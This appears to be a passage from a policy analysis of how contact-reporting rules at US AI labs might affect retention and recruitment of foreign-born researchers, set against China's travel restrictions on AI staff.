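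These informal exchanges matter partly because researchers never write down much of what they know. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at the RSIS school in Singapore, expects elite researchers to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. China was the United States' main AI research partner in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025), so a rule that discouraged contact with Chinese researchers would affect a large part of the field.

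### Why researchers have left labs

Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, left Anthropic in September 2025 after nearly a year and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. (A different Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.) In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly an announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description. The other 60% involved internal information he couldn't share.

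His resignation was a loss to Anthropic but not to the United States. He doesn't mention contact reporting, and one resignation can't show how common such feelings are. But his account suggests that a lab can lose a researcher partly because of how it talks about his country, even if it changes no rule that applies to him. A lab that introduced a reporting duty with a speech about Chinese spies might lose people who would have accepted the same duty if the lab had presented it as a rule about bribes and threats.

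Limits on scientific exchange can also lead staff of any nationality to leave a lab. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, left DeepMind after seven years and joined Anthropic in March 2025. Willison wrote in *Career Update* that Carlini moved partly out of frustration over publishing his research.

Rival labs quickly hire researchers and engineers who leave. According to data from the firm Zeki cited by Fortune (2026), Anthropic hired 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, Meta hired 21% and OpenAI hired 14%. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, down from 12 in 2023, while Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025. A lab in Anthropic's position could probably absorb a few resignations over a reporting rule more easily than DeepMind could.

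DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses to keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025). California generally doesn't enforce such clauses, so labs there can do little to stop an unhappy researcher from moving to a rival right away.

Departures are a security problem as well as a hiring problem. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries with researchers who change jobs (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). If a broad reporting rule prevented one leak a year but drove away ten researchers, two of whom took jobs in China, the lab would probably lose more secrets than it protected.

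More recently, the government's order of June 2026 briefly cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from two models. According to Just Security, The Information reported that the order revived worries across the industry about a crackdown on foreign talent. No public figures show whether anyone resigned or turned down an offer because of it, and there may have been few such cases because the restrictions lasted less than three weeks. A permanent restriction on access would give employees more reason to leave than either that order or a duty to report bribes.

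### China's limits on travel

China has gone much further than any US lab is likely to. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Reuters said it couldn't immediately verify Bloomberg's report.

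China has tightened its controls on AI researchers' travel in stages. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, partly because they feared that the executives would leak data or that American firms would recruit them (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). Investment rules that took effect in July 2026 also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, which argues that Western countries should not copy such controls.

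It is too early to say whether the limits work. China's retention rate had already risen by 2025, before the wider restrictions, so they can't be the main cause of the rise. The limits may also hurt recruitment. China now offers foreign scientists a special visa and generous grants but still struggles to attract them, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In 2025, there were 30 Chinese-origin AI researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China.

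US labs can therefore offer the freedom to travel and to leave, which Chinese companies increasingly can't. A duty to report threats and unexplained payments would hardly affect that freedom. SEAD 3's requirement to get approval before a foreign trip would restrict it, and a Chinese engineer might reasonably see the requirement as a milder version of the system at home. China's travel restrictions will also end some conversations whatever US labs do, because the Chinese researchers involved can't come to the conference.

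### What would change the effect

The scope of a reporting rule probably matters most to employees who stay at the lab. In the earlier example of a week in Vancouver, a rule based on nationality could require a researcher to file 22 reports. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly four hours, and she could avoid most of that work by talking to fewer people. The conduct-based rule required two reports, neither about a scientist she had gone there to meet, so it would give her little reason to avoid other scientists.

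A candidate will also want to know who can read her reports. If her manager can see them, she may worry that a friendship in Shanghai will hurt her chances of promotion. Sending reports to an independent recipient would help, but she can't check before she joins whether the lab does this. She will probably ask someone of her own nationality who already works there, so the lab's treatment of its current staff will affect whom it can hire.

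The lab could promise employees on visas that it won't fire them or withdraw their sponsorship over an honest omission or a late report. That would address the consequence they have most reason to fear, with little harm to security, since the lab could still suspend access while it investigated. But the lab couldn't promise that the government would never obtain the reports, so someone with a pending green card application may still be cautious.

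If every US lab adopted the same burdensome rule, researchers couldn't escape it by moving to another one, but they could still choose a university, a start-up or a company abroad. Labs that agreed on employment terms could face antitrust problems, so a common rule might have to come from the government. Labs have less need for a common rule if the rule is narrow, because few people would turn down a job at a frontier lab over a duty to report bribes.

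A single lab would have trouble measuring how a reporting rule affected its hiring. Suppose 60% of foreign-born candidates accept its offers, and the rule reduces this to 57%. The lab would need about 4,200 offers before the rule and 4,200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few labs make that many offers to researchers, and pay and competition would change in the meantime. The lab would learn more by asking candidates who declined whether the rule had influenced them, preferably through an outside firm that kept their names private. It could also ask its staff anonymously whether they had skipped a conference or dropped a collaboration because of the rule, and compare the answers with a survey taken before the rule began.
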